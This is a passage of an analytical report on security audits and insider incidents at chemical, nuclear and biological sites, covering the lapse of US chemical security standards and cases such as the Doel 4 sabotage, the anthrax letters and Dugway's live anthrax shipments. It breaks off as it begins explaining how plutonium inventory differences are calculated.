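Each high-risk plant had to meet 18 performance standards but could choose how to meet them. The standards included perimeter security, access control, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The plant wrote a site security plan, CISA reviewed it, and inspectors were to return every two years to check that the plant was following it. If the plant fell short, CISA could order corrections.

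Employers checked the identity, criminal record and right to work of anyone with unescorted access to sensitive areas. They couldn't check for terrorist ties themselves, because the watchlist belongs to the government. From 2015 CISA offered four ways to get that check done. A plant could send in names directly, use another federal vetting scheme, scan a transport worker's credential electronically, or look at a badge from any federal programme that repeats the check. The last option was considerably weaker, because looking at a badge doesn't show whether the government has revoked it.

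CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. GAO puts the cost to CISA at about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 had been planning an attack on a chlorine tank, but there is no public evidence that any of them was. People on the watchlist are only suspected of terrorist connections, and the list doesn't cover disgruntled employees without such connections, who are the more familiar kind of insider.

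Inspections uncovered weaknesses that insiders could exploit. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found missing or incomplete background checks, poor control of mislabelled chemicals, and unmonitored intrusion alarms, but the officials didn't say how often. GAO tried to examine the old records of inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept them in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged them too unreliable to use. There is therefore little evidence of whether the programme worked during the 16 years it ran.

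### What helped and what didn't

Mitch and colleagues had too little public performance data to rank the regimes they studied by how much security each produced, but they could compare how the regimes operated. The chemical programme's main strength seems to be its flexibility. Government inspectors worked with each site on its plan and accepted alternative measures that achieved the same result. A rule requiring a fence at every site would suit an isolated chlorine plant but make little sense for a university building on an open campus, where locks on the building would be more effective.

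This approach had drawbacks. Two inspectors might reasonably disagree about how much security is enough, and a site with wide discretion may spend too little. Reviewing each of the 3,200 plans is also slow. An inspector who has helped write a plan will probably understand the site better than a stranger would, but is not an entirely independent judge of the plan.

The programme's cybersecurity guidance was also out of date. An earlier GAO review, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the department hadn't reviewed or updated it in more than a decade, and some plants said it no longer applied to them. An inspector using it would have checked defences designed for late-2000s computer systems, but an insider with access to a plant's control system in 2020 could do things that the guidance's writers had no reason to consider.

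Regulators across the industries in the RAND study used penalties sparingly and usually gave an organisation time to correct a problem. In the chemical programme, this meant a remediation plan with steps and deadlines. This approach may have encouraged organisations to be candid, but it works only if an inspector comes back to check that the problem was fixed.

### What has replaced the chemical standards

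The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer recess (Axios, 2023). The programme's authority expired on July 28, 2023, and by September 2026 no mandatory programme had replaced it, so each plant now decides for itself how much security it needs.

At first the roughly 100 inspectors moved to voluntary work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. CISA's voluntary programme, ChemLock, offers free advice, training and site assessments to any facility with dangerous chemicals. But the staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and most on-site assessments stopped.

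Nobody has resumed the terrorist vetting. All six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed named the loss of this vetting as the most serious. GAO warns against generalising from these interviews, but businesses rarely ask for a regulator's background checks to be restored. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary version. The department refused in August 2026, pointing out that it no longer had the legal framework that the old scheme depended on.

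The companies also missed their old contacts at CISA, with whom they said they could discuss weaknesses candidly without fear of punishment. They felt this way even though CISA had the power to punish them until 2023. This suggests that companies can confide in a regulator, provided it rarely penalises them and keeps sending the same people.

### Military agents and international inspections

The US military has its own system, called chemical surety, for nerve and blister agents. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, but defence laboratories keep small quantities for research. People who handle them must belong to a personnel reliability programme, which resembles the human reliability programme for nuclear weapons workers. They must also follow a two-person rule. A certifying official reviews each person's medical and security records before granting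 access, and can suspend it if a supervisor or colleague raises a concern. Army inspectors from outside the site examine the reliability files and watch staff at work.

International inspectors, by contrast, look for governments making weapons in secret. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit commercial plants, usually with two to five days' notice, and compare what they see with the state's declaration of its chemical activities. They have no mandate to check whether the storeroom lock works, and if a plant worker stole a few litres of a controlled chemical, the declaration could still be accurate enough to pass.

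### How these audits differ from nuclear ones

Inspectors visit pathogen laboratories about once a year on average, and high-risk chemical plants used to get a visit every two years. Reactors get far more attention, since some NRC inspectors work there all year.

The gap is wider in testing, because neither the select agent regulations nor the chemical standards required inspectors to stage anything like the mock attacks at reactors, or even the smaller insider tests used at nuclear weapons sites. A laboratory could test whether someone can carry a dummy vial out past a colleague. This would be cheaper than a mock attack and much closer to the real threat, since an insider could take a vial out in a pocket without using force.

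Nuclear and biological regulators can impose similar penalties. The NRC can revoke a reactor's licence, and CDC and APHIS can revoke a laboratory's registration, which would end its work with select agents. Organisations that break the select agent rules also risk fines of $500,000 or more. Severe penalties are rare in both fields. The Federal Select Agent Program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, while two organisations were following corrective action plans and one faced referral to APHIS investigators. By contrast, a chemical plant now faces no federal penalty for abandoning its old security plan.

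## Which audited nuclear sites have had insider incidents?

Insiders have sabotaged and stolen from nuclear sites despite the heavier inspection there. The results of security audits done before an incident usually stay secret, so it is much easier to establish what an insider did than whether an auditor could have prevented it. The 2014 sabotage of a turbine at a Belgian nuclear plant has a fuller public record than most incidents.

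### Doel 4, Belgium, 2014

Doel is a four-reactor plant near Antwerp, run by Electrabel and supervised by Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC). Two reviews from 2012 give some idea of its record before the sabotage.

In March of that year, IAEA experts returned to check what Electrabel had done about 15 safety issues they had raised in 2010. Electrabel had resolved ten and made satisfactory progress on the other five, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2012), and the experts called its response "exemplary". But this was a safety review, mainly of units 1 and 2, and security was not among its nine subjects, which ranged from maintenance to emergency planning.

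The other review did deal with malicious acts. After the Fukushima accident, FANC assessed how all seven Belgian reactors would cope with aircraft crashes, toxic or explosive gases, and cyberattacks. FANC's *Belgian stress tests* (2012) covered the case of an attacker with direct physical access to the plant's computers. The published list of risks doesn't include a worker damaging machinery by hand, but part of the analysis is secret, so Electrabel and FANC may have considered this without publishing it.

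On 5 August 2014, someone at Doel 4 opened a valve designed to drain the turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank in case of fire, and disguised the act. About 65,000 litres drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The reactor shut down automatically, but the turbine was already running dry. The plant discovered the sabotage because of the damage, and no security control had raised an alarm.

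Within a week of the Doel 4 shutdown, regulators thought a worker had probably caused it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Electrabel said no outsider had got in but wouldn't say whether an employee was responsible, Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported.

The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the sabotage didn't affect the reactor. Engineers in Germany repaired the 1,700-tonne turbine for €30 million, and the reactor restarted on 19 December, four and a half months after the shutdown (AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014)). The Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the total cost, including the outage, at just under €140 million.

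Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible terrorist motive, but there is little evidence of one. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, mention footage of another Belgian nuclear facility found in the flat of a suspected militant linked to the Paris attacks. That suggests militants were interested in nuclear sites, but it doesn't show who opened the valve at Doel. Nobody claimed responsibility, and investigators also considered that a resentful employee might have done it. The Brussels Times (2021) reported that the investigation had ended inconclusively after seven years, and BRF reports that the file was closed in 2022.

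Two weaknesses in the plant's own controls hampered the investigators. There was no camera near the valve, and the badge system didn't match each person's access closely enough to their job. Too many people could therefore have been there. (In 2010 the site had 961 employees and about 350 permanent contractors.)

There may also have been warnings. Alex Polfliet, an energy specialist who published a book about the case in 2024, claims that someone had twice tried to sabotage pumps at the plant in the preceding weeks, according to BRF. Polfliet has long been involved in environmental groups, and the claims are unproven. If they are true, Electrabel had reason to tighten its controls before August, even without an auditor's advice.

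Published accounts of the investigation criticise the badges and cameras but don't show whether any security auditor had examined them. These controls were outside the scope of the IAEA's safety review and, as far as the public version shows, of FANC's 2012 assessment. FANC's routine security inspections are more relevant, but without their results outsiders can't tell whether inspectors looked at these controls, missed the problem, or reported it and nothing changed.

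A reasonable audit could probably have found these weaknesses. An inspector could have checked the turbine hall for cameras and asked for a list of everyone whose badge opened the door. But the inspector might still have decided that the turbine didn't need more protection, because damage to it doesn't release radiation. The American target sets would probably exclude it for the same reason.

### What changed after Doel

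FANC ordered more cameras, changes to the badge system and a "four eyes" rule, under which staff may enter certain areas only in pairs. It also asked for extra checks on backup systems. The requirements applied at Doel and at Belgium's other nuclear power plant, Tihange, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. The operator, now called Engie Electrabel, says its current measures against insiders include pairing staff, extra cameras and security training.

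Of these, the four-eyes rule would probably have made the most difference. A camera might have deterred the saboteur or helped identify them later, and tighter badge permissions would have shortened the list of suspects. Neither would necessarily have stopped a worker with a legitimate reason to be near the valve.

An IAEA security mission also visited Belgium, but only after the sabotage, so it does not count as an audit that Doel passed beforehand. The advisory team spent two weeks in the country and concluded that the national system of physical protection was "robust". IAEA's *News* page dates the announcement to 11 December 2014, about four months after the turbine failed.

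The IAEA team's verdict is also weak evidence about security at Doel after the sabotage. The team visited Tihange, a research centre and a transport company. At Doel it attended an exercise by the response force, but such a force could do little to stop someone from quietly opening a valve. Dutch ministers nevertheless cited the "robust" finding when members of parliament asked about the sabotage (Tweede Kamer, 2015). A follow-up mission in 2019 found "significant enhancements" since 2014, but that team also visited Tihange and not Doel.

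A narrower audit of Electrabel in 2016 found 26 major failings in the handling of classified documents at five units, including both power plants, according to The Brussels Times' *Rigorous audit on how Electrabel ensures document security*. This is consistent with the IAEA's finding, because a country's physical protection can be good while an operator mishandles classified documents. But anyone who took "robust" to cover everything an insider might exploit would have been misled.

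### Tihange, 2015 and 2016

In 2016, a representative of Electrabel told a Belgian parliamentary committee that the company undergoes about fifty audits a year. The hearing, recorded in *La culture de sûreté des centrales nucléaires de Tihange* (Thiébaut, 2016), concerned repeated breaches of operating rules at the Tihange nuclear plant. The breaches were minor compared with sabotage, and they count as insider incidents only if the careless rule-breaking was dangerous enough. But there is a public account of what the regulator found and what happened next, which the Doel case lacks.

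In August 2015 FANC reported breaches of the plant's technical specifications to prosecutors. It suspended the authorisations of four people in the Tihange 3 reactor's operations department and demanded a plan to correct the problems. Electrabel held information sessions for staff, analysed the causes and added checks.

In May and June 2016 the plant again operated outside its specifications. The representative conceded that staff had noticed too late and that the additional barriers hadn't worked properly. The event received the lowest of the seven ratings on the international scale for nuclear incidents. This is closest to the "unrepaired" failure class, although Electrabel did attempt a repair. The regulator had seen the problem and imposed penalties, but a similar one occurred within a year.

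### Three American sites

In 2012, someone apparently sabotaged a diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California, which the NRC supervised. Bunn and Sagan attribute the sabotage to an insider and think the aim was to send management a message, not to spread radioactivity. Diesel generators can power a reactor's safety equipment if the grid fails, so inspectors would have had more reason to worry about this machine than about a turbine. The suspected tampering doesn't show which control failed, and the case can't be categorised without the NRC's confidential findings.

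An earlier American theft is much better documented. In January 1979 David Learned Dale, a temporary contractor, stole two cans of low-enriched uranium powder from General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), a handbook of cases for teachers of nuclear security, describes a site with checkpoints, badges and locked stores. On the night of the theft, guards admitted Dale outside his working hours without the right badge, as they had done several times before. Inside the building, a door that should have stopped him had a faulty lock.

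The manager learned of the theft the following Monday, when he found Dale's letter demanding $100,000. The FBI soon identified Dale, partly from his handwriting, and recovered the cans from a field three miles away. Dale received a 15-year sentence.

This account doesn't include the plant's earlier inspection results, so the class of audit failure is unknown. The case does show that a compliance check would have revealed little, because the plant had a badge rule and a lock. A tester who arrived at night with the wrong badge would probably have found the first weakness in a few minutes.

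At Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, a control did catch an insider. In March 2009 a technician named Alex Maestas tried to leave the plutonium facility with a piece of contaminated gold worth about $2,000. He set off a contamination monitor for staff, and his explanation did not hold up under questioning. He had worked there for over ten years and reportedly had no criminal record.

The device that caught Maestas was there to protect people from radiation. Audits would have helped if a Department of Energy inspector had once made the laboratory fix or recalibrate the device, but it isn't known whether that happened.

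### Koeberg, South Africa, 1982

Koeberg, near Cape Town, was still under construction when Rodney Wilkinson bombed it. It had a perimeter fence, a checkpoint and a second security gate before the main reactor building, but apparently no vetting of staff or monitoring of their behaviour. The results of any earlier security audits are unknown.

Wilkinson was an anti-apartheid activist who had deserted from the army. He stole site plans while first working at Koeberg and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), which persuaded him to go back and carry out the attack. He smuggled in four mines, which exploded on 18 December 1982, a Saturday, when few people would be on site. The reactors did not yet contain nuclear fuel. Hobbs and Moran estimated the damage at about $50 million and the delay at 18 months. Wilkinson fled the country, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission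 granted him amnesty in 1999.

The managers had foreseen an attack. One later recalled that they had picked 16 December, a public holiday, as the likely date, which was the date Wilkinson had originally planned. They were much less prepared for an attack by someone who worked there. Wilkinson had rehearsed by bringing harmless contraband through security. At least once, a guard caught him and let him off with a warning.

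An audit that examined vetting would presumably have found that there was none. The weakness was out of scope if auditors visited but never asked about vetting, and unrepaired if they reported the problem and managers ignored them. There is no basis for choosing between these explanations.

### Conspiracies in Russia, and a spy at Almelo

In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan cite the case as evidence that insiders do conspire. Nobody can say whether an audit failed without knowing the site's audit record and how the authorities uncovered the plot. A failed attempt to get past a second keyholder would be good evidence that the vault's controls worked, but a tip-off would not.

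A better-documented conspiracy at another Russian facility, Elektrokhimpribor, included the director of stable isotope production and the deputy head of finance, as well as engineers, chemists and technicians. They diverted part of an isotope solution and hid the loss. Some colleagues knew and excused the theft, saying there was no other way to make money (Camp and Williams). Because the director was involved, an auditor who relied on the director to explain the production figures could have been misled.

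Insiders can also take information. In 1974 A. Q. Khan, who later helped Pakistan build its nuclear weapons, spent 16 days at the Almelo enrichment plant in the Netherlands translating secret centrifuge designs that his clearance didn't cover. The plant's rules required special approval for his visit, notice to a Dutch ministry and an escort inside the security perimeter. According to Hobbs and Moran, his employer seems to have deliberately skipped the approval, and staff routinely ignored the escort rule.

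A colleague reported Khan three times for keeping restricted information at home, but no official investigation followed. This resembles an unrepaired weakness, except that the warning came from a colleague rather than an auditor. No audit result from before his visit is known.

### Comparing the cases

| Site | Oversight and last known result | What the insider did | How it came to light | Class of audit failure |
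|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 4, 2014 | FANC; "exemplary" response to a safety review in 2012; security results unknown | Drained the turbine's oil | Automatic shutdown | Out of scope for the published reviews; unknown for security inspections |
| Tihange, 2015–16 | FANC; violations reported in August 2015 | Broke operating rules again | Staff noticed late | Unrepaired; the fix did not hold |
| San Onofre, 2012 | NRC; result unknown | Apparently sabotaged a diesel generator | Unknown | Unknown |
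| Los Alamos, 2009 | Department of Energy; result unknown | Tried to take contaminated gold | Contamination monitor | None shown; a control worked |
| Russian weapons site, 1998 | Unknown | Conspired to steal 18.5 kg of uranium | Unknown | Unknown |
| Elektrokhimpribor, 1990s | Unknown | Diverted isotopes as a group | Unknown | Unknown |
| Koeberg, 1982 | Unknown | Bombed the unfinished plant | Explosions | Unknown |
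| Wilmington, 1979 | NRC; result unknown | Stole low-enriched uranium | The thief's letter | Unknown |
| Almelo, 1974 | Company committee and Dutch ministry; result unknown | Copied centrifuge designs | Colleague's reports, then foreign enquiries about parts | Unknown |

Only the two Belgian cases in this table can be classified, and Doel only in part, so the table can't be read as a list of audit failures. For all of the cases, the public record does not show that an auditor tested the control that later failed and wrongly passed it. That may well have happened somewhere, but these cases are not evidence of it.

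The better-documented cases suggest that insiders often give a site some warning. A guard caught Wilkinson with contraband, Dale got through the gate several times before the theft, and a colleague reported Khan. Camp and Williams compared seven nuclear and radiological cases, including Doel, Koeberg, Wilmington and Los Alamos, and did not find a strong culture of reporting concerns in any of them. Co-workers at American reactors also apparently failed to report Sharif Mobley's militant remarks.

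Hindsight exaggerates this pattern, because guards everywhere catch people with forbidden bottles, and nearly all of them mean no harm. Still, an auditor would learn more by checking how managers handled ten recent irregularities at a site than by reviewing the written rules again. In *Insider Threat* (2018), Edwards, Scott and Rodger of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory raise a related concern that sites may rely too heavily on assurance and on rules such as vetting.

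The evidence for other patterns is weaker. Five of Camp and Williams's seven cases involved money, but three of those five followed the economic collapse of the Soviet Union. Two of the seven insiders were temporary contractors, which may mean that sites watch contractors less closely, or only that they employ many of them.

No auditor is known to have uncovered any of the thefts or acts of sabotage in the table. This is only weak evidence against audits, because an explosion or a ruined turbine is obvious without one. Quiet thefts would be a fairer test, but they are the cases most likely to be missing from the table. Police happened to catch the man who stole uranium from Russia's Luch institute while they were following his neighbours.

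Sites also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they do discover. Camp and Williams mention embarrassment and the loss of public confidence. The table also leaves out audited sites that had no insider incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often audits fail or how many incidents they prevent.

Some of the secrecy is now hard to justify. Electrabel changed Doel's badge system and added cameras more than a decade ago, so FANC could probably publish what its inspectors said about the old measures without helping a saboteur.

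## Which audited biological and chemical sites have had insider incidents?

The best-documented case is Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the Justice Department blames for the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI investigated for seven years, and a court later opened his psychiatric records to a panel of experts. But the result of any security audit at his laboratory before the attacks is unknown, so the case is better evidence of how the Army screened its staff than of how that screening was audited.

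### The anthrax letters, 2001

Ivins joined the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, in 1980. In 2001 federal law still regulated only laboratories that shipped select agents to one another, not those that merely kept them. The Army had its own regulation on hazardous biological substances, which was about 22 years old. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) disclosed that in 2002 Army auditors found that two of the three laboratories at Fort Detrick hadn't heard of this regulation and the third ignored it as outdated. Presumably nobody had been auditing the laboratories against it.

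Most of the controls on staff came after the attacks:

| When | Rule or check |
|---|---|
| About 1980 | Army regulation on hazardous biological substances, ignored or unknown at Fort Detrick in 2001 |
| 1980 | Background check on Ivins by the federal personnel office |
| 1997 | Federal registration of laboratories that ship select agents |
| 2002–2003 | Federal rules on possession, with an FBI check on each person |
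| 2003 | Army "biosurety" programme, which tracked stocks more closely and came to include regular medical and behavioural screening |
| 2009 | Periodic reinvestigation of staff with clearances |
| 2012 | Suitability assessments for the most dangerous agents |

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two of the dead worked at a postal centre in Washington, which stayed closed for more than two years.

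No control at Fort Detrick is known to have shown that anything was missing. The first sign came in early October 2001, when doctors diagnosed a photo editor in Florida with anthrax. Investigators took until 2007 to trace the anthrax to a flask of spores that Ivins had created and looked after.

Meanwhile, investigators had pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who had virtually unrestricted access to the same strain when he worked at the institute in the late 1990s. They eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

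Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. He never stood trial.

### How strong is the case against Ivins?

The Justice Department concluded that Ivins acted alone. Its evidence included his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, his habit of posting packages under false names from distant post offices, and what he said to colleagues and in group therapy. The genetic link to the flask was the most direct evidence. The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review it.

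The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from Ivins's flask, but that the science alone could not establish its origin. Some of the matching mutations could have arisen independently, and the FBI hadn't rigorously explored that possibility. The laboratories that supplied samples for comparison had also worked from imprecise instructions. The review committee took no view on anyone's guilt and did not examine the rest of the criminal investigation.

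Prosecutors therefore relied partly on ruling out other suspects, as many as 419 people who could have reached the flask or the spores that Ivins had shared with other researchers. Poor security weakens this kind of argument. In 2002, a team from Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the institute and found that its personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. A test tube of spores from Ivins's stock had also sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building.

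The Justice Department replied that the FBI had investigated everyone with card access to the containment rooms and everyone else with "theoretical access" to the spores. Card records are separate from staff lists, so this reply addresses the database errors reasonably well. It is less convincing about the test tube, because the people who could open that refrigerator might never have needed a card for the containment rooms.

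The panel that read Ivins's psychiatric records found the FBI's case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). This is weaker support for the case than it seems, because a psychological history can show that someone was unfit to work with anthrax but is poor evidence that he mailed it. The panel's chairman had also consulted for the FBI on the same investigation, and emptywheel's *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011), a critical blog post, objects that the panel started from the scientific claims the National Academies had just questioned.

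Ivins was probably guilty, but this hasn't been proven. The case is still relevant to audits because the institute's weaknesses existed regardless of who posted the letters. If the panel is right about his medical history, the Army shouldn't have let him work with anthrax even if he was innocent.

### Ivins's screening history

The chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorised the panel in 2009, at the Justice Department's request. Its nine members, six of them psychiatrists, had records going back to 1978, two years before Ivins joined the institute.

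They concluded that Ivins already had a diagnosable mental illness when he arrived. According to *Panel*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, his history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax, had the Army known about it. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. But he did name a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, whom he had seen about a year before joining. The background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records, although he had signed several waivers that would have let them.

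Ivins's paperwork contained other clues. At a meeting described in NTI's *Risky Business*, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten said that Ivins had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and that nobody had followed up. Ivins's therapists had also sent in letters that should have caused concern, but officials did not read them because of their "length and illegibility".

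A better search of criminal records wouldn't have helped much. According to *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013), Ivins had committed burglaries and break-ins over about 20 years without getting caught, and had told only his psychiatrists. The screening depended on what he chose to disclose and on somebody reading it.

The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* reports that one colleague complained Ivins was a "manic basket case" and another remembered him weeping at his desk. In his last months at the institute he had a black eye from a drunken fall, and many who noticed his decline reported nothing. Colleagues often notice warning signs before an insider acts. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried their supervisors or co-workers beforehand, though it covered only people who went on to commit sabotage.

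Ivins kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters for six years after the attacks. The Army learned that in December 2001 he had secretly swabbed for anthrax spores outside his secure laboratory without promptly telling his superiors, according to Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation*. It still granted him a security clearance in September 2004. It withdrew his access to the strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. It withdrew his access to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident immediately.

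The panel went further and said that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". Its evidence shows more clearly that they could have been prevented than that they could have been anticipated. Enforcing the clearance standard would have kept Ivins away from anthrax without anyone predicting a crime. Anticipating the letters would have been much harder. The panel's members reject the idea that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

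### Could an audit have stopped Ivins?

Two outside reviews found security weaknesses at Fort Detrick in 2002. The Sandia team reported that new staff began work with dangerous germs before their background checks were complete, that no rule governed the movement of specimens between buildings, and that staff were much less committed to security than to research. The Army's auditors reported that pathogens had no minimum standard of protection like the one for nuclear and chemical weapons. Both reviews took place after the anthrax letters, so neither counts as an audit of the institute before the incident.

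According to the panel's summary, Ivins also had "unrestricted and unobserved access" to the containment rooms at any hour. An auditor can't record a breach of a two-person rule where no such rule exists. No audit from before 2001 is known to have covered solitary work or staff screening, so the most likely type of failure is that these risks were out of scope.

If an auditor had looked, the screening failure would not have been hard to find. An auditor who pulled 20 personnel files and asked what had been done about each odd answer would not have needed psychiatric training to notice a question mark that nobody had followed up. Ivins's file might not have been among the 20, but investigators who ignored the clues in his file had probably ignored similar clues in others.

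The panel recommended that the military require medical waivers from everyone seeking or keeping a clearance, and train investigators to pursue signs of mental illness. On the civilian side, a National Academies committee, in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), and a federal advisory board had both considered intrusive monitoring of scientists and found too little evidence to justify most of it. Culp objected that they also had little evidence for the alternative they preferred, a "culture of responsibility" in which scientists report concerns about themselves and each other. The behaviour of Ivins's colleagues supports his objection.

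Culp also criticised the discretion that the 2012 select agent rules gave each laboratory. Regulators had proposed requiring the official responsible for compliance to have appropriate training and expertise, but dropped this after public comment. Their guidance suggested no role for medical or mental health professionals in deciding who gets access, so a laboratory could follow it and still have nobody qualified to assess a letter from a therapist.

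### Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory, 2019

The Public Health Agency of Canada inspects pathogen laboratories and also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, so it was inspecting one of its own branches. The results of the laboratory's inspections before 2018 are unknown.

In July 2019 the laboratory removed two scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and her husband Keding Cheng. According to documents the government released in February 2024, the intelligence service, CSIS, concluded in 2020 that Qiu had concealed her work with Chinese institutions and deliberately passed them scientific knowledge and materials. Internal investigators also reported more ordinary breaches, such as leaving visitors without the required escort. Qiu denied wrongdoing. The police had charged nobody when the documents were released, so no court had tested these conclusions.

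In 2018 the agency learned that a Chinese patent named Qiu as an inventor, and it commissioned an inquiry, which reported in March 2019. At the end of that month the laboratory sent Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in a shipment that Qiu had helped to arrange and the agency had approved. She and Cheng kept their access for another three months. The agency dismissed them in January 2021.

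Canada's health minister admitted in 2024 that the laboratory had been lax about its security rules. An inspector could have discovered the missing escorts by watching the corridors for a day, but it isn't known whether any inspector looked. The delay after March 2019 is easier to classify as an unrepaired weakness, because the agency had a report about two employees and left their access in place. That report came from a special inquiry, however, not a routine audit.

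Routine audits would have had more trouble detecting the undisclosed collaborations, because an inspector who counts vials and checks door logs has no reason to search foreign patents.

### The Integrated Research Facility, 2025

The Integrated Research Facility is also at Fort Detrick, but it belongs to the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. It studied Ebola and other dangerous viruses, so it was subject to inspection under the select agent rules. The results of those inspections are unknown.

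In April 2025 the health department halted the facility's research and placed its director on leave. The department said publicly that personnel problems among contract staff had damaged the safety culture. News reports citing unnamed officials said one worker had made a hole in a colleague's protective equipment during a personal dispute. If the reports are correct, a worker with authorised access committed sabotage that could have killed someone.

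The accounts suggest that other staff or managers found out about the tampering, but not how long that took. No detailed public inquiry is known, so this report does not assign the case to a class. Auditors can check that staff examine their equipment before each use, and those examinations might well protect the victim. But auditors are unlikely to hear about a quarrel between two contractors unless somebody in the building tells them.

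### Texas A&M University, 2006–2007

Texas A&M was registered to work with select agents, and federal inspectors visited it early in 2006. At about the same time, a laboratory worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from an agent she was not approved to handle. Doctors diagnosed her that April. The university was required to report the infection immediately but took a year. Three other workers had meanwhile tested positive for exposure to Q fever, and the university had not reported that either.

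Edward Hammond, an outsider who ran a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered all this by requesting the university's documents under the state's public-records law. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent work in mid-2007 and sent a team, which found many more violations, including access by people without approval. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

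The insiders here were mostly the people who knew about the infections and kept quiet. The inspectors of early 2006 can't fairly be blamed for missing a disease that nobody had yet diagnosed. But if unapproved access was already common when they visited, they missed that too, and they might have found it by comparing the list of approved people with a few weeks of laboratory notebooks.

CDC relied on the university to report its own accidents, so an inspector who read only those reports would have seen no sign of the infections. They were recorded in the university's medical files and emails, so Hammond could find them by requesting records by post.

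### Dugway Proving Ground, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax for uses such as testing detectors. The anthrax was supposed to be dead, but some of it was live. Nobody at Dugway is thought to have meant any harm. The federal government inspected Dugway as a registered laboratory, and Dugway must have renewed its registration several times while the faulty shipments continued.

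In May 2015 a private company told CDC it had found live spores in one of these shipments. CDC traced the material to Dugway, according to the U.S. Army's accountability inquiry, *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Further checks showed Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade. The Pentagon identified nearly 200 laboratories, some of them abroad, that had received suspect material. Nobody fell ill, though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

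Investigators blamed an unreliable method of killing the spores and an inadequate test of whether it had worked. The Army's inquiry also criticised complacent leadership at Dugway. The staff had followed a written procedure and had test results, so their paperwork would have passed a compliance check.

Inspectors probably missed a weakness that was within their scope. The safety of the shipments depended on the procedure, and they had several chances to examine it over ten years. Their instructions may have covered only live agents and excluded material that Dugway had declared dead, in which case the weakness was out of scope. Either way, a simple performance test would have revealed it. Inspectors could have sent some of the "dead" samples to another laboratory to see whether anything grew. The company that raised the alarm had in effect run this test for its own purposes.

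### Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, France, 2015

There is much less public evidence about insiders at chemical sites, and the old American inspection records help little. One attack in France became widely known because it included a murder.

In June 2015 Yassin Salhi, a delivery driver, killed his employer and drove a van into an industrial gas plant owned by the American company Air Products at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, near Lyon. He rammed a store of gas cylinders, causing an explosion, and a firefighter overpowered him as he tried to cause another. The plant was not destroyed, and there was no major release.

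Salhi was an insider because he delivered to Air Products regularly and had authorised access, although he didn't work for the company. A guard checking his identity that morning would have found the expected driver in a familiar van. French intelligence kept a file on him from 2006 to 2008 and then let it lapse, and it isn't clear that the plant could have learned about the file.

French inspectors supervised the plant under the European rules for sites with major chemical hazards, which are mainly about preventing accidents. We don't know what, if anything, the inspectors had said about deliveries. Salhi killed himself in prison that December, so there was no trial that might have revealed more about the plant's security. After the attack, the government ordered extra security checks at hazardous sites across France, which suggests that officials doubted whether the existing inspections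 covered deliberate attacks well enough. This failure seems to fit the "out of scope" class best, but that is only a guess.

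## Can an audit of the inventory reveal a theft?

Counting or weighing the stock is the most direct way to check for theft, because the auditor looks for missing material rather than weak locks. How well this works depends mainly on what the site keeps. An auditor can count sealed cans but has to measure powders and liquids, and those measurements are never exact. Bacteria can grow back after a theft, and a thief can copy a file without removing the original.

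### Weighing plutonium

At the end of each accounting period, a nuclear plant measures its stock and calculates the inventory difference:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

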